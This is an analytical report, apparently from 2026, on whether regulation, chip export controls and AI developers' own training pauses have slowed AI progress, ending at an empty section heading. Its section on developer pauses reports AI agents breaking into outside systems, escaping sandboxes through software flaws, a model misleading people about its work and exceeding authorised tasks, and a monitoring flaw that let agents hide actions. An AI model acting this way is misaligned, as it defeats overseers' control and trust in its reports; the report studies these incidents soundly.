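The pace may have slowed a little, because the order kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 for two weeks, and the 26 June letter didn't extend their exemption to Fable 5. Anthropic uses its own models to write most of its code, and some of its staff spent those weeks on the new classifier and on talks with the government. Nobody has published a measurement of the time lost.

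Public benchmarks couldn't detect a loss of this size anyway. At the recent rate of progress, a complete stop of 19 days would leave the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index about 0.7 points below trend, and Epoch's routine recalculations can change a score by more than that. Claude Fable 5.2's score in November was on trend, which is evidence against a slowdown of several months at Anthropic but not against one of two or three weeks.

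The order may matter more for what developers now expect. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export, whereas the order treats remote use of a model as one. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government hadn't published the order, so other developers don't know what would prompt another. Some may show their models to officials earlier, and others may release weaker versions. Either response would affect the industry but would be hard to trace to the order.

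### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The Fable 5 suspension is difficult to study because it was worldwide, so no country kept access to the model and could serve as a comparison. Italy's ban on ChatGPT is easier to study because programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access throughout. Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to those concerns.

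Economists have compared them with Italian programmers by a method called difference-in-differences. If $Y$ is average output, the estimated effect of the ban is

$$\big(Y^{\text{Italy}}_{\text{during}} - Y^{\text{Italy}}_{\text{before}}\big) - \big(Y^{\text{others}}_{\text{during}} - Y^{\text{others}}_{\text{before}}\big)$$

For example, if Italian output fell from 100 to 92 while output elsewhere fell from 100 to 97, the estimated loss would be 5. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the effect of anything that affected all the countries equally, such as Easter.

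Kreitmeir and Raschky's two papers on Italy's ChatGPT ban reached different results. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), a study of over 8,000 professional GitHub users, reported that Italian output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which replaced it a year later, covers more than 36,000 users and compares Italy with Austria, France and Spain over four working days. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, though they did slightly less routine work such as closing bug reports. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two days. The economists' explanation is that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing beginners down.

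Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They compared users in Italy with users in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all, and found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%. The use of new programming languages, which they treat as a sign of learning, fell by 8.4%. In their data, beginners gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, the opposite of the earlier result.

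Both could be right if a beginner gets more done in the first few days without a chatbot's mistakes but less over a month without its help. However, all these comparisons include only one country with a ban. Anything else that changed in Italy that month, such as a large employer's deadline, would look like an effect of the ban, and adding more Italian programmers to the sample doesn't fix that. A longer period allows more time for such a coincidence, so the 6.4% figure covers the more relevant period but is also more likely to be distorted by one.

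The ban was also easy to get around. Kreitmeir and Raschky found signs that Italians turned to virtual private networks and similar tools, which hide a user's location. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed legal. The studies therefore measure the partial loss of one chatbot that could not yet open a programmer's files or run tests. Losing a modern coding agent would probably disrupt a programmer's work much more.

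Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the ban hurt the share prices of small and new Italian companies more than those of others. This fits the idea that cheap AI helps small firms compete with large ones, but share prices reflect what investors feared, and the ban ended before most of it could happen. None of these studies examines whether the ban delayed OpenAI's next model, though a month without Italian users is unlikely to have done so.

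### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act could affect development more directly, because it regulates the companies that train models as well as the products they sell. Its requirements have taken effect in stages (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
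| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must say that they are automated, and AI-generated content must carry labels or machine-readable marks |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Postponed duties for high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Postponed duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

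Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order changes. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also restrict a model's access to the European market. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

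A company with annual revenue of $50 billion, close to recent estimates for OpenAI, would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, or 11 days of sales. It might accept that if obeying the rules meant releasing its best model months late. Losing the European market would cost far more, so the Commission's power to restrict access gives it more influence than its power to fine.

By late November the Commission was still asking questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as the 24th, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives it as the 29th. In one set, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside evaluations. The other set went to more than 30 companies that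 hadn't published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents, including how they had changed their practices in response. Campaigners and some members of the European Parliament want the Commission to go on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

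So the Act has changed the direction of development a little, since companies now have to build in labels and marks and write documentation. Changes in safety work are harder to attribute to the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), but several of them already published safety policies. Meta didn't sign. If the code slows development, Meta should gain on its rivals, but one company is too few to test this.

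The clearest European delays came before the Act applied, and they affected access. Besides the Italian ban, Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about two months later than in most of the world, while a privacy regulator was asking questions. In 2024 Meta said it would not release models that handle both images and text in the EU because the rules there were unpredictable. In both cases the companies had already built the technology and were selling or sharing it elsewhere.

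Postponing the high-risk duties until December 2027 should make it easier to deploy AI in sensitive areas such as hiring before then. If the duties slow adoption, European firms should adopt AI in these areas faster before that date than after it, compared with uses the duties don't cover. Firms may also prepare early, which would make the difference harder to detect.

American law has mostly required disclosure too. California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require permission to train or release a model, so its direct effect on speed should be small.

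### Chips for Chinese developers

Export controls on chips have lasted much longer than any ban on a model, and they restrict hardware that developers need for training. American companies have needed a licence to ship Nvidia's H100, a powerful AI chip, to China since 2022. In October 2023 the US extended the controls to chips sent to other countries for companies headquartered in China. But the rule didn't expressly mention renting, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains, so Chinese companies rented time on restricted chips in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere.

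A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre gives a Chinese company more computing power than roughly 750 H100s. The rule also covers chips already in place, and requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that operators already serving Chinese companies need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

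ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, against about 20 million that the leading chip designers have produced worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. The Institute for Progress, an American think-tank, puts the smuggled share at a fifth and remote access at nearly a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. These shares are uncertain because smugglers don't report their sales, but both estimates suggest that China obtained a great deal of computing power despite the controls.

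China would probably have less compute even without controls. In written testimony to a US congressional committee, Brookings Institution researcher Chan attributes the shortage to both limited capital and the controls. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that Goldman Sachs expected five large American companies to spend about $764 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related investment, and four large Chinese ones about $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. ChinaTalk estimates that the rest of the world has about six times China's compute, so the difference in spending could explain a gap of this size on its own. The two causes overlap, though, because Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips.

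The Chinese government has also contributed to the shortage. In January 2026 the US began reviewing licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). But China has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to make companies use domestic chips.

### How far Chinese models lag

For some time the best Chinese models have been around six months behind the best American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI comparison that puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. According to the article, the gap between Chinese and Western models is likely to grow to as much as nine months.

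A steady lag in months can mean a growing gap in capability. When the record on Epoch's index rose 6 points a year, a six-month lag meant a gap of 3 points; at 14 points a year, it means 7. Chinese models have therefore sped up about as much as American ones, but the gap between them has widened.

Chinese developers also learn from American models by *distillation*, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. Heffernan summarises an analysis by the Institute for Progress in which a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would produce a lead of 13 months, and unauthorised distillation wins back about half of that. If we assume that each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount to the lead, then

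$$\text{lead} = \frac{13}{\log_2 16} \times \log_2 R \approx 3.25 \log_2 R \text{ months}$$

where $R$ is the compute ratio. If Chinese developers lost all their remote access, about a quarter of their compute, $R$ would rise from 16 to about 21 and the lead from 13 months to a little over 14. Stopping distillation would add 6.5 months to the present lead. On these rough numbers, American companies' own defences against distillation could hold Chinese models back several times as much as the government's new rule. The calculation spreads the loss of compute evenly, however, and the real loss would fall heavily on a few companies.

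News from Chinese developers fits this. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule is very unlikely to have caused the delay, since it had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported it, but the source expected the rule to push the release into 2027.

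Moonshot, which trains mostly on rented chips overseas, is more exposed. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, and it expects the usual six-month gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Hindustan Times reports that Tencent's president has also told analysts its model training will slow. These delays are forecasts, and some may not happen, because officials will judge licences case by case and Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe.

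Chan told VOA that limits on distillation matter sooner, because they affect the later training that refines a model, while limits on compute matter more for a flagship model's initial training. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that this later training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. If Chinese companies shift their compute the same way, a shortage of chips will slow both stages.

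### Do the controls slow China or strengthen it?

People who think the controls work can point to the lag, the expected delays and the trouble companies took to rent or smuggle chips. Qian argues that China's other advantages don't make up for the shortage. Abundant electricity helps run inefficient chips, for example, but can't replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks.

The opposite reading is that scarcity pushes Chinese companies towards efficient models and domestic chips, which would change the direction of their work as much as delay it. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, in the state-run Global Times, quotes an analyst who says a longer halt in Nvidia's shipments could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Another expert quoted there concedes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time"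 but thinks China can do as well or better at making AI cheap and widely available.

Some signs suggest greater efficiency. Z.ai says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), matches models with two to three trillion. Moonshot credits the gains in its Kimi K3 to changes in architecture and denies that they came from distillation. Both companies are describing their own products. It also isn't clear that scarcity makes developers efficient, since Mertens and colleagues estimated that Microsoft, which had plenty of chips, used training compute far more efficiently than DeepSeek did.

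The share of China's AI chips that are made domestically is a poor measure of whether the country is catching up, and total compute is a better one. UBS, a bank, expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Both can be true, because Chinese chips could take most of a market that stays small once foreign chips disappear from it.

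The interpretations also cover different periods. Export controls could slow Chinese models in 2027 and still strengthen China's chip industry in the 2030s, because Chinese chipmakers might have attracted less money and fewer customers if Nvidia had been free to sell there. The lag in Chinese models doesn't yet show whether the controls will strengthen the chip industry.

The February deadline offers a better test of the first. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. All four face the same American defences against distillation, so if Moonshot's and Alibaba's releases slow much more than the others' during 2027, the chip rule is the likely cause. Alibaba's large stockpile of Nvidia chips could hide the effect for a while.

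## Have AI developers' own pauses changed the pace?

AI developers' own pauses have probably delayed progress by no more than a few weeks so far. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their training several times in 2026, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release. Most of these pauses were much shorter than the usual gap between releases, and Anthropic's newest model is in line with the earlier trend. Anthropic's current delay of at least six weeks is more substantial, but its effect won't be visible until the company trains and releases its next model, in 2027 at the earliest.

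### What stopped in 2026

Most of the pauses came after the companies' AI agents got into outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI announced its August measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest run had restarted. Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

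| Dates | Company | What stopped | What continued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August, two weeks | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Some other research, under new controls | Resumed on a smaller scale by 18 August |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Restarted, though some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
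| August, several weeks | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Lower-risk training | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| 20 September – 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | Product releases and security tests | Resumed after 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later GPT-6 models | Shelved; OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra |
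| November – January or later | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | Smaller-scale research | Still on hold in early December |

Both companies concentrated on reinforcement learning in the summer. In this kind of training a model runs programs and uses tools many times, so it can do damage long before any customer has it. OpenAI's first reaction went further than the two-week pause. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. On 18 August many jobs involving GPT-6 Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either. It also hasn't said when the hold on its largest run began, but the incident behind it happened in July, so the hold lasted less than two months.

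Anthropic used its pause to build a classifier that detects a model's attempts to probe or leave its test environment. Anthropic later wrote that "the majority of RL [reinforcement learning] has resumed", so the pause may have been broader than the label "higher-risk" suggests.

Anthropic had already slowed some of its work before the summer. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, after engineers found that they were producing new environments faster than they could check them. The engineers flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped building most new features. It still made a major release, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June.

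OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company then had teams of agents attack its restricted environments, and they found unknown software flaws that let them escape. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training 11 days after stopping, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before 29 September, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Customers therefore got new models while OpenAI had paused training of its best ones.

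In a separate case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and needed less help with complex jobs, but in internal tests it sometimes misled people about what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI hoped to build later models on the same base model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. The decision delayed an upgrade for customers, but OpenAI could still use much of the training it had paid for.

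Anthropic's November decision differs from all of these because no incident prompted it and it affects pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company is using the time to protect its models from theft, fix security holes and move capability researchers to safety teams. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the smaller-scale research that continues will make up for some of the delay, though far from all of it. He has promised to extend the delay if progress on security isn't good enough by January. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It had released Claude Fable 5.2 earlier the same month.

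### Pauses against the release calendar

About ten weeks passed between OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 in late June and its launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A two-week pause is a fifth of that. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, then Fable 5.1, then Fable 5.2 in November, about 11 weeks apart on average. Only Anthropic's current delay and perhaps the hold on OpenAI's largest run amount to at least half of such a gap.

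A pause needn't delay the next release by its full length, since a company can bring forward testing or other work it would have had to do anyway. Even if every pause had stopped all progress at the company, most would have been too short to have a detectable effect. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, two weeks of lost progress would amount to about 0.5 points, 11 days to 0.4 and six weeks to 1.6. Only the six-week loss is larger than the changes in scores when the index is routinely recalculated.

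GPT-6 Astra's high scores are poor evidence on this question. It came out six days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so most of its training must have happened earlier. OpenAI also said the runs it had held back were for future versions. Fable 5.2 is a better test because it came out more than two months after Anthropic's summer pause, but its on-trend score again rules out only a long slowdown.

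The new safeguards could delay AI development more than the pauses did. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and it estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. If a developer had to monitor everything, 83% (1/1.2) of its compute would be left for other work. If its compute doubled every year, this would keep it a constant three months or so behind. OpenAI's actual loss is smaller because much of its computation doesn't need this monitoring, but the loss continues after training resumes.

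### What the companies' policies require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
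- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from nothing more than a general goal.

On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it slowed the model's development as the framework requires, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical and that its new safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. The threshold is therefore a condition for going ahead, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the company can meet it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defends this approach in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In her view, pacing means developers take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay.

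The weakness is that OpenAI decides both whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Outside checks have begun, but they are incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported in October that a pilot review had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

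Since April 2025, the framework has also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This exception makes sense if the rival's model has already created the danger, since holding back then protects fewer people. But it also lets the least careful company weaken the others' standards.

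Anthropic made a similar concession to competition on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do, and the company no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It now relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports. The old pledge was less binding than it looked, because earlier versions already let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

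These policies explain little of what happened in 2026. OpenAI's framework required it to slow down over Astra in August, but its two-week pause was a response to the July incident. Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after dropping its pledge. Managers' judgement and public incidents seem to have mattered more. When a company relies on judgement, competitors can't know in advance whether it will pause, so they have less reason to risk pausing themselves.

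### Proposals to slow everyone at once

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They fear that automated AI research could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

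Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* summarises its three steps. Companies would first admit independent evaluators to work inside them, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in the United States and other democracies would then coordinate their pace, and eventually countries, including China, would coordinate too. The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China.

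If every large developer wants to go slower, an obvious question is why they don't just do so. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that in theory they could at any time, and list competition, profit and the president's opposition as the obstacles. As in the race models, a company that slows down alone gives up its position without removing the danger from its rivals. How long it can afford to do so depends on its lead. If it is $L$ months ahead and slows to a fraction $r$ of its rivals' speed, its lead lasts

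$$\frac{L}{1-r} \text{ months}$$

Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose it in a year if it progressed 25% more slowly than its rivals. A single six-week delay would use up half the lead, so the company could delay once and stay ahead, but it would soon fall behind if it paused for six weeks before every new model.

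The events of 2026 fit this better than the stronger claim that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training during the summer while dealing with security incidents, so neither gave the other a clear advantage. Anthropic's present delay is a harder test, because Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Investors haven't reacted badly so far. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day it announced the delay, according to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, although one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

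### What has happened since October

The proposals haven't yet produced a binding limit. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September to police themselves, but by the end of November there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. OpenAI and Anthropic have partly kept their promise to give evaluators full, employee-like access. They have let some in, but with less access than promised, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks one reason is that the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

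On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which says that only a law can make every company comply. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists its five principles for one:

- Companies would have to assess risks before training a model and using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models and could block dangerous ones.
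- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop its successor.
- A regulator could stop the training or release of models above set capability levels if their safeguards weren't strong enough.

The waiting period is the most direct limit on speed. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety research. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would be about as long as the current gap between Anthropic's releases, so a new model could hardly help build its immediate successor, and developers would have to use older models instead. The effect would be smaller if the wait overlapped with the testing companies already do before release.

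OpenAI's leaders responded the same day and instead proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit. Both this proposal and Amodei's capability levels require an agreed measure of model capability. That measure would have to specify the scaffold used in testing, because a company could otherwise stay under a limit by testing its model in a poor one.

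Critics disagree about whether such rules would be too strict or too weak. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb the cost of compliance and small ones can't. The two companies with the most revenue would gain from rules that kept competitors out. But Anthropic's delay is some evidence that its concern is sincere, since the delay puts it at a disadvantage while others continue. Mowshowitz worries more that companies could satisfy the rules only on paper. Axios reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think the best internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would take the lead. The decision on a law will fall to the Congress that Democrats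 will control from January 2027, the month Anthropic plans to resume training.

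## What do forecasts assume about technology and policy?

The best-known AI forecasts make detailed assumptions about technology and few about policy. Some extend a past trend, and so assume that investment and regulation will keep affecting progress as they have so far. Others choose not to model deliberate slowdowns. Published dates also differ because forecasters are predicting different things, from an AI that can replace a company's programmers to one that beats nearly all professionals at their desk jobs. A short pause would shift these dates by less than the existing uncertainty about the trend, but a lasting cut in the growth of compute could shift them by more.

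### METR's time-horizon trend

METR's time horizon is the basis of many forecasts. METR pays skilled people to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $b$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

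*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that $h$ had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the same figure and suggests that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation error that had inflated recent results, so the true doubling time is probably a little longer than 89 days.

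Forecasters who use this trend start with today's horizon and keep doubling it. The calculation has no term for policy. Investment, chip controls and release decisions all influenced the models METR tested, so the trend includes their past effects, but nobody can use it to predict the effect of changing one of them.

Time horizons measure a model and its scaffold together. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers try a new model on a small set of tasks, choose a suitable scaffold and adjust it before the main test. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says that most models ran in a single METR scaffold, with slight changes for o1. However, METR found that commercial coding scaffolds had no significant advantage over its own.

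METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring of 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) found no later update in METR's data as of October. The uncertainty is large even below the limit. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes, so forecasters also have to specify how reliable the agent must be.

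### As fast as technically feasible

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, mainly forecasts when a company will have an *automated coder*. This is an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecast dates are conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible, with, for example, no government stepping in to slow it down. The group's earlier documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. The group now considers a conditional date more informative than one that includes guesses about politics. If a treaty delayed the automated coder by five years, that wouldn't make the forecast wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

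The group's favourite method uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is $U$ now, has to reach $U^*$, and the excess over 1 doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

$$D \log_2 \frac{U^* - 1}{U - 1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, uses a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in about May 2028.

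Kokotajlo's forecast depends heavily on its starting value for uplift. Anthropic employees surveyed in April estimated their own uplift at about 4, while a METR study that probably underestimates it found between 1.04 and 1.2. If Kokotajlo's other numbers stay the same, a present uplift of 4 shortens the wait to 13 months, and 1.2 lengthens it to 33 months.

The full model also uses METR's horizons and the leading AI company's revenue, and all three methods give similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but it would be more so if the methods were independent. The same people chose the parameters, and all three methods share a model of how compute and algorithms grow. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters.

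AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update shortened the group's forecasts slightly. His median for full automation of AI research and development is the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him. His colleague Brendan Halstead is more cautious. His results from the model were a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he lowered these to 60% and 80% because the model may be missing something.

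Institutions affect these forecasts despite the condition. The model requires a projection of compute, which depends on how much investors will spend. Halstead says he has become more optimistic about that spending since the group last updated its figures. Revenue serves as a sign of capability, but it also depends on prices and how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

It can also be hard to tell a technical delay from a chosen one. Halstead thinks poor judgement and misbehaviour in AI systems could become the main obstacle to an automated coder. If a company stops training for two weeks because its agents keep escaping, that looks like a policy decision, but the company may also be fixing a fault that would have made the agents less useful.

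### Later dates for a harder target

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that

- outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, at the 2025 standard, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, and
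- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the experts' medians imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the later 2050s.

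A company could have an automated coder for years before anything met this definition. An AI that replaces programmers might still fail as a tax adviser or a film editor, and failing at one such occupation would be enough to fail the test. Policy also affects whether a system meets the definition, because a system that a government bans or a developer withholds isn't commercially available. The question is about what a panel will agree on, so forecasters have to predict the panel's judgement as well as the technology. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the wording of another of the institute's questions, and a commenter there defends asking people about others' views as a way to get more honest answers.

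The experts also disagree with the AI Futures Project about the near future. On 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is a doubling about every seven months, which matches the trend since 2019. But the median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030. Together, these answers imply that the horizon would take roughly two and a half to three years to double after 2026. The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps nobody holds exactly this view, but the panel as a whole expected a sharp slowdown. Scarcer chips, harder tasks or regulation could cause it, and the dates alone don't show which.

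### A pause compared with slower growth

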